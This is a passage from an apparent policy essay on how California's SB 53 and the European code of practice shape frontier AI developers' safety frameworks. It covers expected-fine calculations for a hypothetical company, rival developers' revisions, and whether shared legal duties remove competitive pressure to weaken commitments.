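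The last two rows are the best evidence that the law affects wording. OpenAI's 30-day deadline and yearly review match duties in the statute almost exactly. METR published one version of its template before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law and one after, and the European code did not change in between. The additions in the later version fit California's rules on reporting risks from internal use and justifying changes. METR may have had other reasons to revise the template, and no regulator can fine METR for breaking it, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

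So the law seems to have led companies to add the procedures it requires, but whether it led any of them to remove a promise is much less clear. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause within two months of the law taking effect, but its chief scientist blamed competitors racing ahead. Its models were also getting closer to the thresholds at which the promise would have been hard to keep. The European duties had begun only a few months before California's, which makes their effects hard to separate. And the law covers every large frontier developer that does business in California, so there is no similar group of companies outside it to compare.

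The fines also seem too small to explain much thinning. Suppose Merrow's framework contains twelve commitments, each with a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, and the Attorney General wins the maximum penalty for one breach in five. Merrow's expected fines would be $120,000 a year. Cutting the framework to four commitments would reduce them to $40,000. A company worth billions wouldn't rewrite its safety policy to save $80,000 a year, although its lawyers might do so to avoid bad publicity.

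If a European fine is $300 million and a breach has only a 1% chance of leading to one, the expected cost of twelve commitments is $1.8 million a year, and cutting eight of them saves $1.2 million. A larger penalty gives Merrow more reason to keep its promises, but also more reason to make fewer of them. The European code limits such cuts by requiring some content, such as the four risks. California's list of subjects limits them only weakly.

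Keeping two documents may protect a developer less than it hopes. California law defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition, even though the company wrote a separate document for regulators. The Attorney General could therefore argue that the promise to halt is also binding, though no court has decided this. A false statement about the voluntary document could also be illegal, because the law bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

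### Does a shared duty remove the disadvantage?

The more hopeful prediction is that a company will commit once its rivals have to. California's law requires xAI and Meta, like Anthropic, to publish a framework, so they can't gain an advantage over Anthropic by having none. A developer that ignores its own framework now risks a penalty it didn't face in 2025.

But the law doesn't require competitors to make the same commitments. If Merrow's framework requires six weeks of outside testing and a competitor's requires none, both companies can obey the law and Merrow still reaches the market six weeks later. Anthropic's decision in February suggests it saw the same problem, since it complained about unilateral commitments even though all its large American competitors were already subject to SB 53.

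Federal vehicle standards require every manufacturer to certify that its brakes meet the same test, so a firm that passes loses nothing by saying so. Regulators could write such a rule because they knew how to test a brake. For frontier AI, they would first have to agree on a threshold, such as METR's eight-hour hacking challenge, and then keep changing it as models improve. A common threshold that is a year out of date could be worse than a developer's own, because companies could truthfully certify that they met it.
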